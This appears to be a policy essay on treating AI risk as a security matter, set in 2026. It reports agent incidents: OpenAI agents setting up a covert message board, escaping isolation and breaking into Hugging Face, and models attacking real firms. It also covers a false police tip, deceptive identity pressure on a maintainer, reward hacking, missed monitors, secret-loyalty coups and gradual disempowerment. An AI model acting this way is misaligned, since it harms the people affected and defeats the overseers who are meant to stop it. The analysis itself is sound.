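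The risk is especially high when a model can't complete a task by permitted means. Stopping brings no reward, so a model with a strong tendency to persist may try something forbidden. An agent may also collect passwords, computing power and internet access whatever its goal, because they help with almost any task. It may resist being switched off, since it couldn't then finish the task. Yoshua Bengio raised this concern in his testimony to the US Senate in 2023.

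Tests can miss the problem if a model behaves differently when it recognizes them. Suppose a model oversteps in 1 of every 100 tasks that it treats as real, but in only 1 of every 10,000 that it treats as tests. A developer who ran 1,000 tests that the model recognized would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If customers gave the model a million tasks that it treated as real, it would overstep about 10,000 times.

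Most of those failures would be minor. For one to become a catastrophe, the system would need the ability to do great damage and access to something important, and people would have to notice too late or be unable to stop it. The system would be harder to stop if copies were running on machines the developer can't reach. Copies also share the model's faults, so thousands could overstep in the same way at once. None of this requires a model to hate people or have a long-term plan.

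In July 2026, days after IST's survey of security practitioners closed, AI companies began to disclose real cases of models acting against instructions.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In May 2026, OpenAI was training new research models on isolated virtual computers. It had not given many of them internet access or a way to contact one another. On May 12, an agent left a note on an internal server that stored software, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents began using the server as a message board and found a way to reach the internet through it. One of OpenAI's teams saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

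On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI's security team closed one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which also erased the board. The company then resumed its cybersecurity tests. By July 8 agents had rebuilt the board and regained internet access.

Some agents were stuck on a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. They looked for solutions elsewhere, including at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20.

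OpenAI blamed the intrusion on reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication and agents' adoption of one another's goals. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the intrusion. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they continued because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

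Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left. One paused because it had no permission to attack a real company, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". A human employee would probably have asked who had the authority to approve the attack.

The episode fits only half of the definition of loss of control, because the agents acted outside human control for days, but OpenAI readily regained control once it understood what was happening, since it could still stop the runs. OpenAI found that its existing system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it had not applied that system to these tests. An independent researcher later found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May 13, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed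 Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner had mistakenly left the connection open.

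Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

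Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely took this at face value. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped.

On September 9, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation and disclosed a fourth case, from January. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it received. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not change its actions much, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. The researchers concluded that the model was reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The research model's decision to stop also looked less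 reassuring, because that model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

These models treated real companies as part of a test and behaved worse, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic found no sign that the models had hidden their actions, coordinated with other agents or pursued any goal beyond the assigned task.

All four cases began with an instruction to hack something, and Anthropic thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A month later it disclosed milder cases, some of them unrelated to hacking tests. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder while inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. The site marked the tip as spam and the police never acted on it. Anthropic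 attributed most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. These cases did little damage, but they are better evidence than the hacking tests that the tendency isn't limited to hacking.

### The British tests

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who reviewed changes, and edited its earlier messages to look harmless when somebody challenged it. The volunteer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm and contained the incident within about an hour of discovery.

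AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so no agent had to escape. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the task look impossible within its scope. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

### A cyberattack, a testing error or misalignment?

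On July 21 OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident" and stressed the models' advanced hacking skills, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent. Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* that Delangue asked OpenAI for full records and $100 million in computing resources for defence.

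Others blamed the people running the tests. Experts whom Shah cites pointed out that OpenAI's test environment was not fully isolated. The security practitioners in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) drew their main lessons from missed warnings and weak governance. The security expert Bruce Schneier emphasized the models' conduct. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), he calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way its owner never intended.

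| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Agents stole credentials and entered companies' systems | Why they attacked targets that nobody had assigned |
| Testing error | Properly sealed networks would have prevented Anthropic's incidents | Why different models behaved differently in the same test |
| Misalignment | Some models continued despite signs that their targets were real | Why the same model oversteps far less often under other conditions |

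Comparing models on the same test can help show whether the fault lies in the test or the model. In AISI's exercise, the test was broadly the same for every model, but Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. These runs weren't fully independent, because some agents reused accounts left by earlier ones. Anthropic's simulation of its own incident is cleaner evidence that the model matters. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

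A model's behavior also depends on the conditions it runs in. When OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround its models in the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the ExploitGym test fell by a factor of more than 100. Either a better-behaved model or a better-secured test could have prevented much of the damage, so it's misleading to ask which was the real cause.

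According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with the British report, since AISI has no model to sell. OpenAI also acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them, and it put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

### Washington's response

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the incidents by warning of "loss of control" and calling for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call. Trump blamed such concerns on "negative forces" and had repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

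On September 29, however, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to make sure they don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check these controls, an outside auditor will assess them, and a board committee will oversee the work.

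This arrangement draws more on corporate accounting than on defence. It treats the company's own product as a possible source of danger, which the June order's cyber-only test did not. But the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, so each company can choose who checks its models and, for now, how they are checked.

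On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, whose stated task is to keep America in the lead, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Choosing Clayton gave AI policy a strong national security dimension, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, although the Force is meant to coordinate policy, not to regulate. Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to its methods and the Federal Reserve's as models for managing AI risk. According to Christoph (2026), in *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* on the conservative website RedState, the Force's first meeting reportedly settled on three areas of risk: cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

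Loss of control thus reached an intelligence chief's agenda under a president who had dismissed the risk. The incidents seem to have put it there when years of warnings had not, probably because they resembled problems security officials already handled. A model that quietly gave biased advice would have been harder to get onto that agenda.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report to him. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the Force's charter includes the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to report hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards to the government. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the plan had no lasting basis in legislation.

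On October 9, after Anthropic's latest disclosure, officials said without waiting for the report that companies must now notify affected parties and deal with such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. A Federal Trade Commission spokesman said this was "not optional".

The Force described the incidents as "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Fraud normally implies a person who intends to deceive. Pennsylvania's law against false reports to the police applies to "a person" who knows the information is false, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when Claude sent it.

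### The case for using security methods

Ordinary security measures detected or limited several of these incidents. A cybersecurity alert led OpenAI to its agents on July 19. AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through an anonymity network, and the public software library's defences removed the program that Mythos 5 had uploaded. By contrast, Anthropic's alignment tests had not revealed before release that Mythos 5 could behave so badly.

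Security officers also plan for the worst by assuming that somebody will get through the first barrier and adding others behind it. AI developers and testers can take similar precautions without settling what a model believes or wants. AISI now recommends that testers assume a capable model may try to exceed its task. OpenAI expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

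An AI system that acts against instructions resembles an insider, an employee who abuses legitimate access, more than a foreign hacker. Intelligence agencies guard against insiders by limiting what each employee can reach, keeping records and requiring a second person to approve dangerous actions. An AI company could apply all of these measures to its agents.

Safeguards designed against malicious users can also help when an AI system acts against instructions. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, because a filter that recognizes an attack can stop it whether the idea came from a person or the model.

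Incident reporting is another useful habit if the reports contain enough detail. A normal report on a break-in records which machines the intruder reached and what it took. Anthropic's July report recorded these details well but gave the wrong explanation. Anthropic's researchers corrected it by studying the models' reasoning, rerunning the episodes and examining the models' internal activity. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found that a draft of the EU's code of practice required developers to analyse the root causes of incidents, but the EU had not yet described how to do so. Any duty to report that the Force recommends could require companies to preserve the model and its records for outside investigators.

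### Where the enemy model breaks down

Security methods rely partly on deterrence, which is unlikely to work on a model that is cheating on a test. A government can punish the company behind the model, which may lead it to take better precautions, but the company did not order the attack.

Identifying the culprit helps less with an AI agent than with a human intruder, who might give up or go elsewhere once a route is closed. In July, OpenAI's security team closed the agents' route and rebuilt the server, but nobody had yet corrected the habits the agents had learned in training. When OpenAI then set agents to work on the same kind of near-impossible task, they found another way out within days.

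A company cannot keep the danger outside when it builds the system and needs to use it. Human insiders also usually act alone, whereas OpenAI's agents shared discoveries and drew one another into the attack. Monitoring has a related weakness. When Anthropic tried a new system that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

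Filters detect particular kinds of harm. A filter that detects hacking would be unlikely to stop a false tip to the police or a subtle error in safety research. It also does not change the model's tendencies, so the danger returns whenever someone removes the filter to run a test.

Developers therefore have to change the behaviour itself. OpenAI is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. Anthropic found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Its newer models took harmful actions 30% of the time, down from 80%, but that is still far too high for a system with access to anything important. They took those actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody can be sure how they would behave in a real one.

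Until training works better, developers depend on containment, which has to hold against models that are getting better at finding flaws. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment before the July incident, but its agents escaped through flaws nobody had known about.

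## Do security framings cover dangers with no outside attacker?

OpenAI's security team could respond to the Hugging Face intrusion because agents had entered servers and set off an alarm. Some of the dangers people expect from transformative AI involve no break-in or alarm, and others come from the leaders whom security agencies serve. People could lose influence over their economies and governments through millions of lawful decisions. A president or the head of an AI company could use obedient AI systems to take power. A defence ministry could put unreliable systems into service because it fears falling behind.

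### How people could lose their influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system plotting to take it. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems depend on them. People can vote and boycott, but they also have leverage because factories, tax offices and armies can't run without them. If AI systems could do that work better and more cheaply, this leverage would disappear, and votes and boycotts would probably become weaker too.

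In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national output as pay, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. The economy therefore consists mostly of people producing things for other people. A company that replaces its staff with AI could cut its costs, and its competitors would have to do the same or lose customers. Employing people also involves taxes and safety rules that don't apply to AI. People who expect machines to take over a skill have less reason to learn it, so employers come to depend on the machines sooner. As wages shrink, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

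Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people start with all the income in an economy, and their income grows by 3% a year while the economy grows by 10%. After 20 years they would be about 80% richer, but their share of all income would have fallen to about 27%. This is relative disempowerment, and it could feel like prosperity. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

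Governments have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights. Kulveit and colleagues say this need helped bring about democracy in South Korea and Taiwan. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies' profits and policed its streets with machines would have less reason to care what the public thought.

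Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined its followers' communities tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such an ideology spreading even with few human believers. These systems could also become many people's main source of news, advice and affection, and so influence what those people want.

Companies that profited from automation could spend part of the profits on lobbying and persuasion. That could make it harder for people to notice they were losing influence and to use one kind of influence to protect another, for example by voting for a tax that pays everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues add that making each AI system do what its owner wants would not solve the problem, because the owners would be under the same competitive pressure. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing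 gradual disempowerment.

### Why there is no attack to detect

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. An intelligence agency would have little to look for, because no foreign government gives an order, nobody breaks the law, and every manager who replaces a worker with AI has a sensible reason. A company that refused to automate would probably lose business without changing the outcome, so this is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

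Many practitioners in IST's survey recognized this danger, but it is less clear what a security agency could do about it. Statisticians could track labour's share of income, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and how many official decisions go without human review. That work would suit a finance ministry or statistics office better than a defence ministry. A security framing could even speed up the process if fear of a rival led the government to push companies and the armed forces to automate faster.

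Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the scenario treats people as too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that its feedback loops all make matters worse, while real societies also produce feedback that slows a technology down. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. Jedlička also expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the systems arrive. If so, gradual disempowerment might come with some very visible events.

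The objection is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mainly to explain why it might fail. Its success probably depends on when it starts. Dockworkers can close a port by striking today, but they couldn't if the port no longer needed them. People would therefore have the most power to resist early on, when they had the least evidence of harm. Jedlička gives a reason to think a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but doesn't show that the conflict would end well for most people.

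Pensioners are another reason for doubt, since they keep a great deal of political influence without working. But they live in states that still depend on other people's work, and nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when it needs almost no one's labour.

### A coup that needs few people

In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials sent tanks into Moscow to seize power. Their forces never stormed the Russian parliament, where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days. Seizing a country usually requires the cooperation of many people, some of whom refuse.

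Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle to a coup. AI systems that surpassed the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking could do much of the work of soldiers and civil servants, and might obey anyone who controlled them. The paper identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely plotters, and argues that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

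They describe three conditions that would make a coup easier. A leader could have the state's AI workers and soldiers built to obey that leader personally. A developer could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally until it controlled something important. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. The plotters would not need to have an army at the start. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, also covers private groups that build their own AI-controlled forces, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

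A plot is more likely to be exposed when more people take part. Suppose each participant has an independent 3% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 200 people then has about a 0.2% chance of staying secret (0.97 to the power of 200). If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people need to know, the chance is about 74%.

Measures against foreign spies can make this danger worse. If a company or government restricts access to its best models, fewer people can notice a hidden loyalty or an improper use. A single national project like the one Aschenbrenner expected would also put the strongest models under one chain of command, and no other group in the country would have models to match them.

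Davidson and colleagues recommend the opposite in several respects. They want AI projects to share access to frontier systems among several stakeholders, audit models for secret loyalties and enforce rules against misuse by insiders. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Wider access gives thieves more opportunities. Letting cleared outside auditors examine a model on the developer's computers would reduce that problem, but every additional auditor is another person a spy could recruit.

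Nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind, so the case for taking it seriously rests on reasoning about future systems. One objection is that armies still consist mostly of people, who could stop a coup that began on a computer, but this protection may weaken as weapons become autonomous. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memorandum of September 30, 2026, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. The US Army plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028. The president could create the command alone, but would have to notify Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander. These plans don't suggest that anyone is planning a coup, but they do mean that the military will soon have to decide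 whose orders such machines should refuse.

AI soldiers might be safer than human ones if their makers trained them to reject unlawful orders, since a machine has no career or family to threaten. That would help only if outsiders could check the training and nobody could secretly retrain the machines later.

Another objection is that the plotter might not end up in charge. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a plotter would have to trust AI systems to seize power while having few loyal people to keep those systems under control. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. This is a reason to think that the coup risk Davidson and colleagues describe would often arise together with loss of control, so an audit that looked for hidden loyalties, both to a plotter and to the AI's own goals, would be especially valuable.

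### The Pentagon's hurry

A state can also endanger itself by using AI before it works well enough. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy signed by Hegseth. He told the armed forces to become "AI-first", described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

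Hegseth didn't define "imperfect alignment". AI researchers would take it to mean models that don't behave as people intend, though he could have meant poor coordination between offices. His detailed instructions favour speed on either reading. He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department would treat barriers in testing as "operational risks".

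Militaries have a good reason to adopt AI quickly. If an enemy's AI can find targets in minutes, an army that takes hours may lose soldiers while it waits for officials to approve a faster system. But the most serious faults can take longer than 30 days to come to light. Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos 5's break-in about seven weeks after launching the model, and corrected its explanation almost six weeks later. If a military had begun using a model with the same history 30 days after launch, it would have relied on it for about three weeks before learning of the break-in, and for about two months before learning that the model had acted recklessly.

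In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a National Defense University publication, Elise Annett and James Giordano write that rapid adoption of AI reconfigures decision-making authority. A staff officer who must answer at a machine's pace may end up approving whatever the machine recommends. An army could lose influence over its own decisions in this way, much as Kulveit and colleagues expect whole societies to.

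### NSPM-11

On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced NSM-25 with a memorandum that tells military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay", though it also includes some safeguards (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed of adoption.

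Agencies must also ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when necessary. A system that ignored its operators would fail this standard even if no attacker had tampered with it, so the memorandum covers one danger without an attacker. Trump also ordered research on controllability, standard testing methods within 120 days and, if funding allows, plans for an AI test range.

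Under another clause, when American forces depend on an AI system, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year.

NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC called such language lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The limits are mandatory for officials, but the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. It also requires AI systems to operate lawfully and respect the chain of command, but doesn't explain what a system should do if an unlawful order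 comes from the top of that chain.

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on September 3, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. The existing directive has no specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) notes that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the definition include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that hits them. This matters because an officer with five seconds to approve each target the software selects may add little human judgment.

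### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clause about suppliers followed a dispute that began the previous autumn. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic let the military use them for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, which resemble red lines that small majorities supported in IST's survey.

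According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. The threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. Formal designations under two laws followed in March.

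The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how the military uses its lawful tools, and that no supplier should have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He later added that the company had expected officials to call it in real time for exceptions to its limits, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that letting a supplier keep this kind of control creates operational uncertainty. A commander who can't predict whether a model will refuse a task does have a problem, even if the supplier's motives are good.

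Anthropic replied that it knew its models' weaknesses and that the models were not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. The two limits were only contract terms, since the company could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and it argued that the designation punished it for speaking publicly. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

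The two courts reached opposite results, mainly because they applied different laws. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. She noted that Michael had told the company "we are very close here" in contract talks a day after Hegseth signed the designation. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect.

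On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The law behind that designation refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to decline certain tasks as manipulation, even without a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions and said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that they also relied on past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

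The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it for department work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

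In securitization terms, officials treated the armed forces' freedom of action as the thing to protect and a domestic supplier as the threat. In 2010, Congress wrote the law at issue in the California case because it feared attacks through global supply chains, and the Pentagon's instructions referred to foreign intelligence services and terrorists. The designation in that case failed partly because Anthropic was not an adversary. Under the appeals court's reading, no adversary is needed, so officials can use the law against an unintended product risk.

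This has mixed effects on the danger of a coup. A company that could lose government business for training refusals into its models has less reason to teach them to refuse unlawful orders. But officials could exclude a supplier that had hidden a secret loyalty in its model without first proving their reasons. NSPM-11's ban on supplier control also has mixed effects. It would prevent the head of an AI company from paralysing the army, but it would also remove one way for outsiders to stop a president who turned the army's AI against the constitution. The memorandum's preference for several suppliers is closer to Davidson and colleagues' advice, but having several is less of a safeguard if the Pentagon makes them all accept the same "any lawful use" clause.

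### Have race and extinction arguments lowered safety standards?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, believe that talk of national security is making the military less safe. Their 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought a society should first decide how much risk it will accept, and engineers should then test a technology against that limit. For nuclear power, he proposed a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

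Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no comparable public decision exists for AI, and that AI companies and safety organizations have filled the gap. They say these groups use an arms race with China and speculative fears of extinction to justify adopting AI quickly, at levels of risk that engineers would reject in an aircraft or a reactor. They call this "safety revisionism". They also say the AI field has borrowed terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" from older engineering fields and removed much of their meaning. A safety engineer tests a particular system for a particular use against a set limit, whereas an AI developer may publish a general model's test scores without setting any limit. The result could be weapons and infrastructure that China finds easier to attack, which would defeat the purpose of the race.

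Hegseth's strategy, published after the paper, is good evidence for the part about the race, because he cited the race as a reason for the military to accept more risk and remove obstacles in testing. The part about extinction has weaker support, since the strategy doesn't mention it. Many people who fear extinction want AI development to slow down, and Anthropic, which often warns of catastrophe, lost military business by refusing two uses. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that Anthropic had put its models on classified networks well before anyone had set a public limit on the risk.

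The best reply to them is that the armed forces have demanding checks of their own. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that the Pentagon requires extensive testing, reviews and management oversight before it approves any weapon system. The California court found that the department and outside cloud companies had independently evaluated each Claude model before using it, and that Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting for its top-secret clearance. Such checks continue in some places under the new strategy. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026 the department has treated AI-written code as unverified, and that a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

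The reply is convincing about the Pentagon's past practice but less so about its future. Many of these rules are department policy, so the Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive them. Testers who need 60 days to examine a model also can't meet a 30-day deadline, however high their standards are. Publishing how often the board waives a testing rule, and how often a model fails after it enters service, would help settle the question.

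### Coverage of seven risks

Security agencies work most easily on a danger when they can identify an adversary, respond to an event and measure the capability behind it. They also need somebody to assign them the job. The table applies these tests to the three dangers above and to four others for comparison. The agencies in the last column are examples.

| Risk | Is there an adversary? | Is there a discrete event? | Is there a measurable capability? | Does an agency have a mandate? |
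|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Yes | Yes, an intrusion | Yes, on simulated networks | Yes: the NSA, CISA and AISI |
| Biological misuse | Yes | Yes, an outbreak | Partly: knowledge is easier to test than laboratory skill | Yes: CAISSI and AISI |
| A rival state's lead in AI | Yes | Usually not, because a lead builds up slowly | Partly: public models and chips, but not secret projects | Yes: intelligence agencies, and the Commerce Department for exports |
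| AI systems acting against instructions | No human one | Often, as in the 2026 break-ins | Partly: models may behave differently in tests | Partly: AISI and the EU's AI Office, but no American agency has a clear duty to test for it |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | No single one, though statisticians could track people's economic share | No |
| Seizure of power from within | Yes, but inside the state or an AI company | Yes for a coup, no for a slow dismantling of checks | Partly: skills are testable, but secret loyalties are hard to find | Partly: courts and legislatures, while security agencies may answer to the plotters |
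| Hasty military use | No | Sometimes, as when a system hits the wrong target | Partly: failure rates on known tasks | Yes: the Pentagon, which is also the user |

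## What other framings are there, and what would each change?

No security agency watches for gradual disempowerment, and no American agency has a clear duty to test whether AI systems will act against instructions. Governments could give security agencies these jobs, or they could frame the danger differently. The existential security and shared threat framings keep the language of security, while risk regulation and "AI as normal technology" mostly avoid it.

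| Framing | What it protects | Main danger | Who acts | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential security | Humanity, including later generations | Human inventions that could end civilization | States and global institutions | Mutual restraint, resilience |
| Shared threat | All states, rivals included | Misuse and loss of control that cross borders | Governments and AI companies, through talks | Red lines, common tests, warnings about incidents |
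| Risk regulation | The public | Unsafe systems | Regulators, accident investigators, courts | Licences, investigations, liability, safety margins |
| AI as normal technology | People and democratic institutions | Accidents, harmful uses, concentrated power | Existing regulators and the organizations that use AI | Resilience, transparency, competition |

### Existential security

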